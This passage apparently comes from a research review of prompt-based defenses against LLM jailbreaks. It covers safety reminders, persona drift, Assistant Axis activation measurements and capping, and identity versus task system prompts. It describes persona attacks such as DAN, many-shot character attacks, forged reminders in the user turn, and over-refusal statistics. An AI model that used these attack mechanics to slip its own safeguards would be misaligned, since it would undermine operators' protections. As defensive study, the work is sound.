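The unrelated exchanges raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62 points, between a quarter and a half of the reminder's gain of 1.37. This may help explain why even a reminder to be helpful stopped many jailbreaks in Weng and colleagues' experiment. At least for a model's manner, the content of a reminder matters a good deal, but any short, orderly exchange that interrupts the earlier text provides part of the benefit.

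For some tasks, the content of the inserted text made almost no difference. The researchers tested four strict output formats that the reminder doesn't mention. Claude Sonnet 5 got the format right 82.1% of the time with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the exchange about unit conversions.

### Placement and persistence

Repeating the instructions worked slightly better than the reminder with its example, but it used about twice as many tokens. The second copy of the instructions was also always right before the question, whereas in half of the tests of the reminder, the question came long after the reminder.

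Ding and colleagues compared placements as well. They put the identity message in the system prompt and tested four Claude models.

| Model | No reminder | In the system prompt | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.67 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.83 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.93 | 2.50 | 2.77 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.40 | 2.73 | 2.88 |

Placing the text after the session worked better for every model, but the system prompt alone gave most of the benefit. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the text after the session included the formatting example. An operator who can write only a system prompt would have lost little in this test, although 30,000 characters is short compared with a long many-shot attack.

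The effect on personal answers lasted. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers inserted up to 20 short exchanges between the reminder and the question, and every answer still scored 3. For Sonnet 5, the score was still near the maximum about 100 messages later, and repeating the reminder every 30 messages added nothing. A different reminder, which restated the session's original goal, lost its effect over the same number of messages. The improvement in formatting also faded, from 12.9 percentage points right after the reminder to 3.3 points later.

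A shorter version may be enough. The identity message alone, about 30 tokens long, brought three of the four Claude models to the maximum score and Opus 4.1 to 2.80.

### What the reminder restores

Ding and colleagues describe the reminder as a general reset rather than a cure for drift, because it also raised the scores of models that had not drifted. Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, went from 0.93 to 2.77, compared with 0.88 after the filler. Sonnet 4.5, which had drifted, went from 0.83 to 3.00, compared with 1.47 after the filler. The reminder therefore made these models sound more like a stock assistant than they normally do.

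The researchers suspect that the reminder makes a model more compliant in general, which could help or harm a defense against jailbreaks. If the operator's reminder is a request to refuse harmful questions, the operator wants more compliance with it. But if the model also becomes more compliant with whatever instruction comes next, and that instruction is the attacker's, the reminder could make the attack easier.

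The study can't show which would happen, because it contains no harmful requests. It measures the manner of a model's replies, and Ding and colleagues warn against using its scores to rank models by safety. A model that names a favorite programming language may refuse to help with a crime as firmly as before. The study's main value for prompt defenses is its comparison with unrelated text, which few tests of safety reminders have included.

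### Assigned characters fade too

Drift can also help a defender, because a character assigned to a model tends to fade. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models system prompts describing eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the murderous computer HAL 9000. The models then held conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

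At ten points in each conversation, the researchers tested the model on separate questions, including harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The models gradually sounded less like their assigned characters and more like they did without one. This happened faster when the user wanted ordinary help. Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest drifted back.

Safety changed in the same way. Models with an assigned character at first answered more harmful requests than the default assistant did, then refused more of them as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire, initially answered a question about how to hurt someone but refused after 102 rounds. But in the interviews, the models also refused more and more harmless requests.

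These results don't fit the simple Bayesian account well. If a model uses its earlier replies as evidence about who is speaking, dozens of replies in the vampire's voice should make later replies in that voice more likely. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the description at the start loses influence as the conversation grows, while the habits from training stay just as strong. However, the character fades more slowly in interviews, which does fit the Bayesian account, since an interview gives the character more chances to show itself.

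The results also don't support Nardo's claim that a model rarely recovers after taking on a bad character. They are only weak evidence against it, though, because the conversations contained no openly harmful replies, which Nardo thought were decisive.

Drift may also stop before a model has lost its instructions entirely. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that, in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service, models drifted from their intended behavior for a while, then leveled off. The paper's explanation is that some forces push a model away from its instructions while others pull it back. Suppose, for illustration, that each turn adds one unit of drift and the model recovers a tenth of the total. Drift then levels off at ten units, because the model recovers one unit per turn, as much as it gains. A reminder that doubled the recovery rate would lower that level to five.

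In the experiments, reminders of the goal reduced drift. Ding and colleagues, however, found that restating a session's goal affected the model's manner only temporarily. These findings can both be true if a reminder mostly prevents drift in what it mentions, since a restated goal doesn't say how an assistant should talk.

### An attacker's character in a long conversation

A character that an attacker describes in the first message will probably be weaker after a hundred rounds of chat, but few attackers need to wait that long. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the character and the harmful request arrived in the same message. Fading does little to stop such an attack, and in the experiment with fictional characters, the models were least safe at the start of the conversation.

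This fading matters more for someone who wants harmful help throughout a long conversation, because they would have to keep renewing the character, and each renewal gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. Talking to the character about itself would slow the fading, while asking for ordinary help would speed it up. The characters in the experiment also came from a system prompt, which an attacker on a public website doesn't control and which models usually treat as more authoritative than a user's message.

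A many-shot attack avoids the problem because it keeps showing the character right up to the final request. The coding sessions suggest that a manner shown in the transcript can last, at least while new turns keep showing it. A short description, by contrast, gets farther from the reply as the conversation grows.

Fading is also a problem for operators, because their instructions are usually short descriptions at the start. The model's training also supports some of these rules, such as refusing to help with violence, but a rule that departs from the model's defaults, such as discussing only cooking, depends entirely on the system prompt. Reminders near the end should therefore matter most for rules of the second kind.

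### Reminders in products

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

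Anthropic has used reminders with Claude. The system prompt it published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 explains that Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message because Claude may forget its instructions over a long conversation. The prompt instructs Claude to follow them if they are relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

Because this text sits in the user's turn, an attacker could add a false reminder that appears to come from the company. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 addresses this by telling the model that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions. A forged reminder can still make Claude more cautious, but it should not make Claude less cautious.

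Some users complained about the reminder in online forums in 2025, saying that Claude turned cold partway through a long conversation or began to question their mental health. According to copies that users posted, the reminder included instructions to avoid flattery and emojis and to watch for signs of mania or psychosis. These complaints don't show how often this happened or how many people the reminder helped.

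They do fit the coding experiment, in which a reminder pushed some models well past their usual manner. A user who has spent hours with a friendly assistant will notice if it suddenly becomes formal, though that change might be what someone losing touch with reality needs.

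## 2025 to 2026: measuring inside the model which character is in place

Ding and colleagues judged a model's manner by its replies. Replies can't show whether a reminder has restored the default character or only given the model an instruction to follow, so researchers need to look at the model's internal activity. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a model's distance from its default character can be measured and affects how readily it answers harmful requests, but they don't report what a defensive reminder does to that distance.

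### Reading a trait from activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called activations. These numbers give a position in a space with that many dimensions, just as two numbers can give a position on a map. A direction in this space can represent a trait if the model shows more of the trait when its activations lie further in that direction.

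Suppose a model had only two activations. Cheerful replies average (6, 9) and gloomy ones average (3, 5). Subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one gives (3, 4), the direction from gloomy to cheerful, which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of one. To score a new reply with activations of (5, 8), a researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4. This score is the reply's projection onto the direction. Cheerful replies score 10.8 on average and gloomy ones 5.8, so the new reply is closer to the cheerful ones.

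The direction might represent something else that cheerful replies have in common, such as exclamation marks. Researchers therefore also test it by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations while it writes. If the replies then become more cheerful, the direction has some causal connection with cheerfulness.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and others published persona vectors, a method that finds such directions from descriptions of traits. Lu and colleagues, who built on it, explain that it can monitor and adjust traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and detect changes in character that further training causes.

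### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They discarded the replies that another model judged not to express the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a point in activation space for each role, and did the same for the default assistant.

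Next they looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction was very similar in all three models, with characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end of this direction but nearer the middle of the other main ones, so this direction seems to measure resemblance to the assistant. For their experiments, the researchers used a simpler version called the Assistant Axis, which is the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles.

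A model's position on the axis shows how far it is from its default, but not which character it is playing. In a large sample of ordinary chats, the main directions along which characters differ accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the replies.

Steering models along the axis changed their behavior. When Qwen 3 32B played a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. Steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the assistant also made two models that had only been pre-trained more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects and develops a character from those already present after pre-training.

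### Which conversations move a model

To see when models leave their default character without being attacked, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

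The result for coding seems to conflict with the shift Ding and colleagues saw after coding sessions, perhaps because the two groups measured the model in different situations. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask personal questions. The two measures may also track different things, since Ding and colleagues report that steering along one axis they tried did not restore the assistant's usual manner.

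In the conversations that Lu and colleagues ran, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. A short reminder near the end of the context might therefore outweigh a long history. However, the latest message usually continues the earlier conversation, so part of its apparent influence may come from that history.

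### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues then tested whether distance from the assistant makes harmful replies more likely. They put a model into each of the 275 roles, asked it each of ten unrelated questions in separate conversations, and recorded its position on the axis as it replied. They followed each of these 2,750 openings with each of 440 harmful requests. The farther the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful requests, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model.

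A correlation of that size explains about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies, so the axis is a useful warning sign but a poor predictor by itself. The character also matters, since a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant. Models near the assistant's end of the axis rarely gave harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default character makes harmful traits possible but not certain.

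The correlation also combines differences between roles with differences within a role. A reading could separate demons from accountants very well and still not help predict which of ten conversations with the same demon will turn harmful. An operator facing one particular persona attack would need to predict differences within that role.

In one case study, ordinary requests brought a model back to its assistant character. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and Qwen moved away from the assistant character and gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background kept it in the broker role. When the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, Qwen gradually returned to the assistant's usual range. In half of the runs, it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport, although it had consistently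 complied with the earlier unethical requests.

This conversation is evidence against Nardo's claim that a model rarely recovers after harmful replies, and it shows that text alone can move the measured position back. However, it is a single conversation, and the explanations were not a defense.

### Holding a model near its default

If distance from the assistant contributes to harm, limiting that distance should reduce harm. Lu and colleagues tried this with activation capping, which leaves a model alone while it is close enough to its default and corrects it otherwise. At each chosen layer, the software applies the formula

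h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to a length of one, h·v is the projection, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

The researchers set τ near the default assistant's average and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. They tested it on 1,100 combinations of a persona attack and a harmful request. Without the cap, persona attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models studied, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful requests alone. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

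These figures are a useful benchmark for reminders. The table compares the cap with the text defenses of Xie and colleagues and of Weng and colleagues. Each percentage is the relative drop in the attack success rate, so a drop from 50% to 20% counts as 60%.

| Defense | Models | Attacks | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Persona attacks | Nearly 60% |
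| Self-reminder | ChatGPT (2023) | Almost all persona attacks | 71% |
| Self-reminder | Vicuna 13B | Almost all persona attacks | 20% |
| Self-reminder | Eight models (2026) | Jailbreaks that had worked before | 57% |
| In-Context Defense | Eight models (2026) | Jailbreaks that had worked before | 48% |
| Safety reminder at the end | Eight models (2026) | Jailbreaks that had worked before | 68% |

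A sentence or two of text can evidently match the cap's percentage, but the comparison is loose because the models, attacks and judges all differ. Lu and colleagues also chose the cap's layers and threshold by comparing scores on the same kinds of tests they report, which may slightly inflate its results.

The cap has an advantage for users, at least on the tests reported, because steered models usually redirected a request toward something harmless instead of refusing it outright. For example, a model playing an extremist who opposed polluting companies suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. But the four tests of ability did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal. Capping also requires access to the model's internals.

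### Adding up examples and steering

The Assistant Axis measures where a model is, but it doesn't predict how many examples an attacker needs to move it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a formula for this, based on Bayes' rule in odds form. Let o be the odds that a model answers as a particular character would. Then

log o = am + b + γN^(1−α).

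Here b is the log odds before any examples or steering, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The exponent contains α, which makes each further example count for less. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log odds. Steering therefore works like a change in the prior and examples work like evidence, and their effects on the log odds add.

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the log odds are −6 + √N. The table shows the probability of the character's answer without steering and with steering that subtracts 2 from the log odds.

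| Examples | No steering | Steering away from the character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| 64 | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The first few examples hardly matter, and then the character takes over quite suddenly. The switch comes when the log odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

In the table, steering postpones the switch from 36 examples to 64.

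To test the formula, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say, for example, that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Before each question they put up to 128 examples, answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three other characters would. They also varied the steering strength, and fitted the formula's four constants to part of the data. On steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation for switching points was 0.97. The formula also fitted three other models well, including Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the characters after only a few examples.

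A correlation of 0.98 was easier to reach because the curves all rise smoothly from near 0% to near 100%, and most of the steering strengths left out fell between ones the researchers had used. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and it fails under very strong steering, when the answers become random. The questions also measure what the model would say about itself, not whether it would help with a crime.

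If a reminder worked like steering away from the harmful character, it would subtract a fixed amount from the log odds, so a many-shot attack would need more examples but could still succeed. A warning that the examples may be a trick could instead reduce γ, the weight the model gives them. Halving γ in the invented case would move the switch from 36 examples to 144. An experimenter could tell these effects apart by measuring the success rate at many attack lengths, with and without the reminder.

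All the examples in the study favored the character, so the researchers did not test refusals. But the derivation in their appendix covers mixed examples, with the evidence proportional to the number of examples for the character minus the number against it, divided by N^α. With the same invented constants, adding 20 refusals moves the switch from 36 harmful examples to 80:

(80 − 20) / √(80 + 20) = 6.

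Each refusal then offsets about 2.2 harmful examples, because it counts as opposing evidence and also dilutes the rest. Anthropic's results for 20 refusals implied a similar ratio of roughly two to one. The close match is partly luck because the constants are invented, but the calculation shows that discounting evidence can make one refusal offset more than one harmful example. The formula doesn't account for order, so it can't be used to decide whether the refusals should come first or last.

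### Whether the characters are separate

Judging by activations, whether a model is the assistant or someone else is less clear-cut than the odds formula and the phrase "competing characters" suggest. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They compared the default assistant with four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote.

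Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role adds to the assistant instead of replacing it. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the assistant and from each of the four roles. Most features linked to the assistant's traits and identity were almost absent in the stories.

They also identified two features that seem to control how fully the model enters a role. One was active in 7.7% of ordinary assistant conversations but in more than 90% of conversations in each role. When the researchers suppressed both features, the replies read like those of an assistant trying to portray a character. If the features do work this way, a reminder could make the model less immersed in a role without making it drop the role. With activation capping, Qwen similarly still accepted the role of the insider-trading broker but offered lawful advice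 or refused.

None of the four roles was a harmful character, and a model playing a villain may keep less of the assistant character than one playing a janitor. Gemma 3 4B is also a small model, although the researchers confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

It is also risky to assume that a direction always means the same thing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to claim that it is conscious. The direction still worked for general science questions, but it reversed for questions about the chatbot's consciousness, so that answers it had marked as false were now marked as true. The effect was much weaker when the model read a story presented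 as science fiction.

Lampinen and colleagues, including Murray Shanahan, say these changes are consistent with a model taking on a role that the conversation suggests. They also found that steering a model along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They did not test the Assistant Axis, but a reading along it that was calibrated on short exchanges could well be misleading after hundreds of harmful examples. Researchers would need to recheck the calibration at that length before using the reading to judge a defense.

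### Refusing without changing character

A reminder might make the model more likely to refuse without changing which character is in place. The best evidence for this is in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), where Zheng, Yin and colleagues measured how safety prompts change activations. They wrote 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones in matching forms, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They gave these to eight models of about 7 billion parameters, with and without a safety prompt at the start, and examined the activations just before each reply.

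The safety prompts moved the models' activations for both harmful and harmless questions in a direction associated with refusal. The models already distinguished the two kinds of question without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably sharpen the distinction. The table shows the effect of Llama 2's official safety prompt on four of the models, with 20 sampled replies to each question.

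| Model | Harmful answered: no prompt | With prompt | Harmless refused: no prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |

Llama 2 already refused all the harmful questions without the safety prompt, and adding the prompt only made it refuse more harmless ones. We would expect this if a safety prompt raises the general tendency to refuse.

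Zheng and colleagues asked their questions plainly in this experiment, without a persona attack, so the prompt had no other character to displace. They also did not measure which character was in place. The default assistant is a character that refuses, so their data could look the same whether the prompt restored the assistant or made the model more likely to refuse.

Weng and colleagues provide another reason to treat refusal as a separate step. In six models that can reason before answering, the activations distinguished harmful requests throughout the reasoning, but strong signs of refusal appeared only just before the answer began. Jailbreaks also avoided refusal in different ways. Some made the request look less harmful to the model, while others left the harm fairly recognizable but produced only a weak tendency to refuse. A reminder could help with the second kind without affecting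 the character. However, Weng and colleagues measured the activations before adding any reminder, so they know how reminders changed the replies but not how they changed the activations. Their helpfulness reminder also stopped some jailbreaks, which is harder to explain by a stronger tendency to refuse.

Researchers could test this directly by adding either a safety reminder or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence to a persona attack, then recording the model's position on the Assistant Axis and its tendency to refuse. If the reminder restores the assistant character, the position should move back toward the assistant end, and the model should also drop the attack's persona when answering harmless questions. If the reminder only strengthens refusal, the position should hardly change, and a model playing a pirate would refuse the harmful request while still talking like a pirate.

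## February 2026: telling the model who it is or what to do, under persona attacks

An operator can write a safety reminder as an identity prompt, which tells the model who it is (such as a safe AI assistant), or as a task prompt, which tells it what to do (such as answer safely). If persona attacks work by displacing the assistant character, restating that character should be the better defense. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared the two on the same models and attacks, with and without example exchanges. They concluded that examples strengthen identity prompts and weaken task prompts, but their data support the claim about task prompts better than the one about identity prompts.

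### The starting point in 2024

The comparison goes back to *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), which combined 1,442 harmful requests with six public jailbreaks and tested 13 models. It compared an identity prompt, a task prompt, and an identity prompt followed by three ordinary exchanges from a public collection of instructions and answers. The table gives averages for the ten open-weight models, calculated from the paper's figures.

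| System prompt | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| Task prompt | 26.7% |
| Identity prompt | 15.5% |
| Identity prompt and three ordinary examples | 24.1% |

The identity prompt lowered the attack success rate for all 13 models, while the task prompt raised it for four. Adding three ordinary examples to the identity prompt made all ten open-weight models less safe and removed most of the prompt's benefit, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became about one percentage point safer. Mou and colleagues did not combine examples with the task prompt, so they could not tell whether examples affect the two prompts differently.

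Several judges also scored the same replies from six of the models. For Mistral 7B with the task prompt, the attack success rate was 43.88% according to one judge and 70.54% according to another. All the judges ranked the six models in the same order, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Two prompts on the same models

Wang and colleagues' identity prompt describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless AI assistant, then instructs it to put user safety first and refuse harmful requests. Their task prompt instructs the model to answer helpfully, accurately and safely, and to refuse requests that could cause harm. Each prompt is about two dozen words long. Because both include an instruction to refuse, the experiment doesn't show the effect of a statement of identity by itself.

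Three of the six attacks, AIM, DAN and Evil Confidant, are persona attacks. The others push the model to begin by agreeing, discourage it from refusing, or disguise the request as poetry. The researchers applied all six to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, which gave 3,120 prompts for each combination of model and defense. One automated judge, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, classified each reply as safe or not.

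The table shows the safe rates. Two of the models appear twice because they can also write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Model | No attack | Under attack | Attack with identity prompt | Attack with task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 99.8% | 86.5% | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Pangu 7B | 99.8% | 84.3% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 7B chat | 100.0% | 79.0% | 94.6% | 96.5% |
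| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 97.3% | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.4% |
| Pangu 7B, reasoning | 75.0% | 42.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8% | 35.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek 7B chat | 54.8% | 21.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

Both prompts helped every model with reported results. With the identity prompt, Qwen3-8B almost returned to the safe rate it had without an attack. The identity prompt did better than the task prompt on three models, by 2.8 to 13.4 points, and one or two points worse on Pangu and Qwen 7B. Its advantage was weaker than in SG-Bench, perhaps because the wording was different.

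The three models that did worst under attack have no defense results, so the table gives little evidence about whether a prompt can protect a model that is easy to jailbreak. In 2023, the self-reminder did little to protect one such model, Vicuna.

Wang and colleagues did not test a system prompt unrelated to safety as a control, though such prompts can have large effects. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave seven models system prompts that described a personality, then reused jailbreaks prepared without any system prompt. On Llama 2 7B, a prompt describing a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, changed another's by four percentage points, and left a third's unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B, one personality prompt lowered an attack's success rate from 54% to 2%.

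A program had tuned these attacks to models without a system prompt, so such effects are less of a concern with the fixed templates that Wang and colleagues used. But with only one wording of each prompt, the results can't show that identity prompts generally work better than task prompts.

### How the persona attacks compare with the rest

Wang and colleagues give separate results for each attack only for Pangu 7B without a defense.

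| Attack | Type | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Persona | 72.1% |
| DAN | Persona | 89.2% |
| Evil Confidant | Persona | 97.3% |
| Forced agreement | Other | 63.1% |
| Refusal suppression | Other | 85.6% |
| Poetry | Other | 98.5% |

The safe rate averages 86.2% for the persona attacks and 82.4% for the others, so persona attacks were slightly less effective on this model. The differences within each group are much larger than the difference between the averages. With a defense in place, only the combined rates for all six attacks are available, so it is unknown whether an identity prompt is especially good at stopping persona attacks, as the character account would predict.

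Attackers can do much better than these public templates. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, used a program that repeatedly rewrites character descriptions and keeps the most effective ones. Qwen2.5 7B answered none of the AdvBench requests when asked plainly, but 95.9% when the prompt included one of these descriptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 0.8% to 43.8%.

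Their defense trains the model to respond to a harmful request in character as it would without the character. It cut the average attack success rate from 60.1% to 5.4% for Qwen and from 30.2% to 5.2% for Llama against characters that a different search had produced. Scores for harmless role-play hardly changed, so a model can apparently learn to keep refusing harmful requests while playing a character. Li and colleagues did not test identity or task prompts, and a prompt that stops DAN may not stop an optimized character.

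An attacker can also use examples to undo an identity that the operator has assigned. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had been given a personality in the operator's system prompt. The attacker's message then contained questionnaire answers typical of the opposite personality. The researchers scored the change from 0 (no shift in the direction the attacker intended) to 100 (a complete reversal). GPT-4o scored 89.94 on one questionnaire, compared with 0 when the attacker filled the context with unrelated text. The experiment concerns personality rather than harmful requests, but it suggests that stating an identity doesn't secure it against contrary examples.

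### Adding examples to each prompt

Wang and colleagues placed three example exchanges between the system prompt and the user's message. The examples were either ordinary questions with answers, such as the capital of France, or refusals, such as declining to explain how to break into someone's account. The table shows how many points each set changed the safe rate by under attack on AdvBench. The averages are calculated from the rows.

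| Model | Identity, ordinary examples | Identity, refusals | Task, ordinary examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Average of these four | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
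| Average of all five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize averages of +2.0 and +2.2 for identity prompts, which leave out the reasoning model, and −6.6 and −8.7 for task prompts, which include it. The +2.0 is also higher than the average of their four results, +1.4. If both prompts are averaged over the same models, examples still hurt the task prompt, but they help the identity prompt only slightly without the reasoning model and not at all with it.

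Adding ordinary exchanges can seriously weaken the protection a task prompt gives. Qwen 7B's safe rate fell from 96.5% with the task prompt alone to 75.3% after the researchers added three such exchanges, which is below the 79.0% it had with no defense. Llama 2 also ended up below its undefended rate.

### Two proposed mechanisms

Wang and colleagues use the Bayesian account to explain why the examples help identity prompts. They argue that the examples count as evidence for the safe assistant role, and they call this role reinforcement.

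They explain the harm to task prompts by attention. If a prompt has L₀ tokens and the examples have L tokens, they estimate that the prompt's share of attention shrinks in proportion to

L₀ / (L₀ + L).

For example, a 30-token prompt followed by 90 tokens of examples would keep about a quarter of the attention it had before. The model would then follow the task instructions less reliably.

But each mechanism should apply to both prompts. Refusals are evidence of a safe assistant whichever prompt comes before them. The two prompts are also nearly the same length, so examples should dilute them about equally. Wang and colleagues add that identity prompts benefit from coming first in the context, where tokens tend to receive extra attention. But the task prompt also comes first in their definition of the defended prompt.

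The results don't clearly support dilution either. Wang and colleagues say refusals harmed the task prompt more because they are longer. But without the reasoning model, the two kinds of examples did almost equal harm, and in the one pair of examples printed in the paper, the refusal is slightly shorter. Llama 2 lost 9.7 points with ordinary examples and nothing with refusals, which suggests content matters as well as length.

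Another possible explanation is that a model reads the examples as a demonstration of the task. After a task prompt, three answered questions may suggest that the task is to answer every question. That would fit the results for Llama 2 and Qwen 7B, which lost more with ordinary examples than with refusals, but not those for Pangu and Qwen3-8B, which lost more with refusals.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the mechanisms. Their theory also predicts that adding examples helps identity prompts more and harms task prompts more, but they always used three. Varying that number, and replacing the examples with irrelevant text of the same length, would be a much stronger test.

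### The same test on four datasets

The researchers repeated the experiment with requests from HarmBench, SG-Bench, and XSTest. Examples slightly reduced the average safe rate across all four datasets, even with an identity prompt.

| Prompt and examples | Average change in safe rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, ordinary examples | −0.6 points | 3.1 |
| Identity, refusals | −0.9 points | 5.4 |
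| Task, ordinary examples | −3.0 points | 7.6 |
| Task, refusals | −4.0 points | 5.4 |

For identity prompts, the spread across models is several times the average, so the average predicts very little about any one model. For ordinary examples, leaving out the reasoning model changes the average from −0.6 to about +0.8 points. Most of that gain comes from Pangu, and the other three models gained only about 0.2 points on average. So the recommendation to combine identity prompts with examples has little support beyond Pangu, at least for ordinary examples.

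Examples don't always make task prompts less effective either. On HarmBench, they raised Qwen3-8B's safe rate with the task prompt from 84.8% to 93.2%, but lowered Qwen 7B's from 94.9% to 80.7%.

In Mou and colleagues' test, adding ordinary examples to an identity prompt raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 4.04% to 10.58%. Wang and colleagues used the same collection of requests and found no change. Their prompts, examples and judge were different, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

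XSTest could have shown how the prompts affect ordinary users, since 250 of its 450 questions are harmless but sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues instead report refusal rates under attack across all 450. Pangu refused 78.0%. Even if it refused every harmful question, it must also have refused about 60% of the harmless ones, although the jailbreak wording around them may have made them look suspicious. Wang and colleagues don't give separate figures for harmless questions with each prompt, so we don't know how often the identity prompt makes models refuse them.

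Results for the older defenses suggest that the form of a defense affects how often the model refuses harmless questions. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest's harmless questions, *SoK* (2026) reports refusal rates of 8.0% with no defense, 22.0% with the self-reminder and 7.2% with In-Context Defense. An operator who cares a good deal about over-refusal may therefore want to consider refusal examples, even where they add little safety.

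Wang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, some of them from 2023. They did not test GPT-4 or Claude, and they say larger models may behave differently. Their only judge comes from the Qwen family, as do several of the models it scored, and they don't report how the results change with another judge.

### Reasoning and refusal

The identity prompt helped the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B more than any other model, raising its safe rate by 38.8 points to 90.8%. Adding refusal examples lowered the rate to 77.6%, which made unsafe replies more than twice as common, though the combination was still much safer than no defense.

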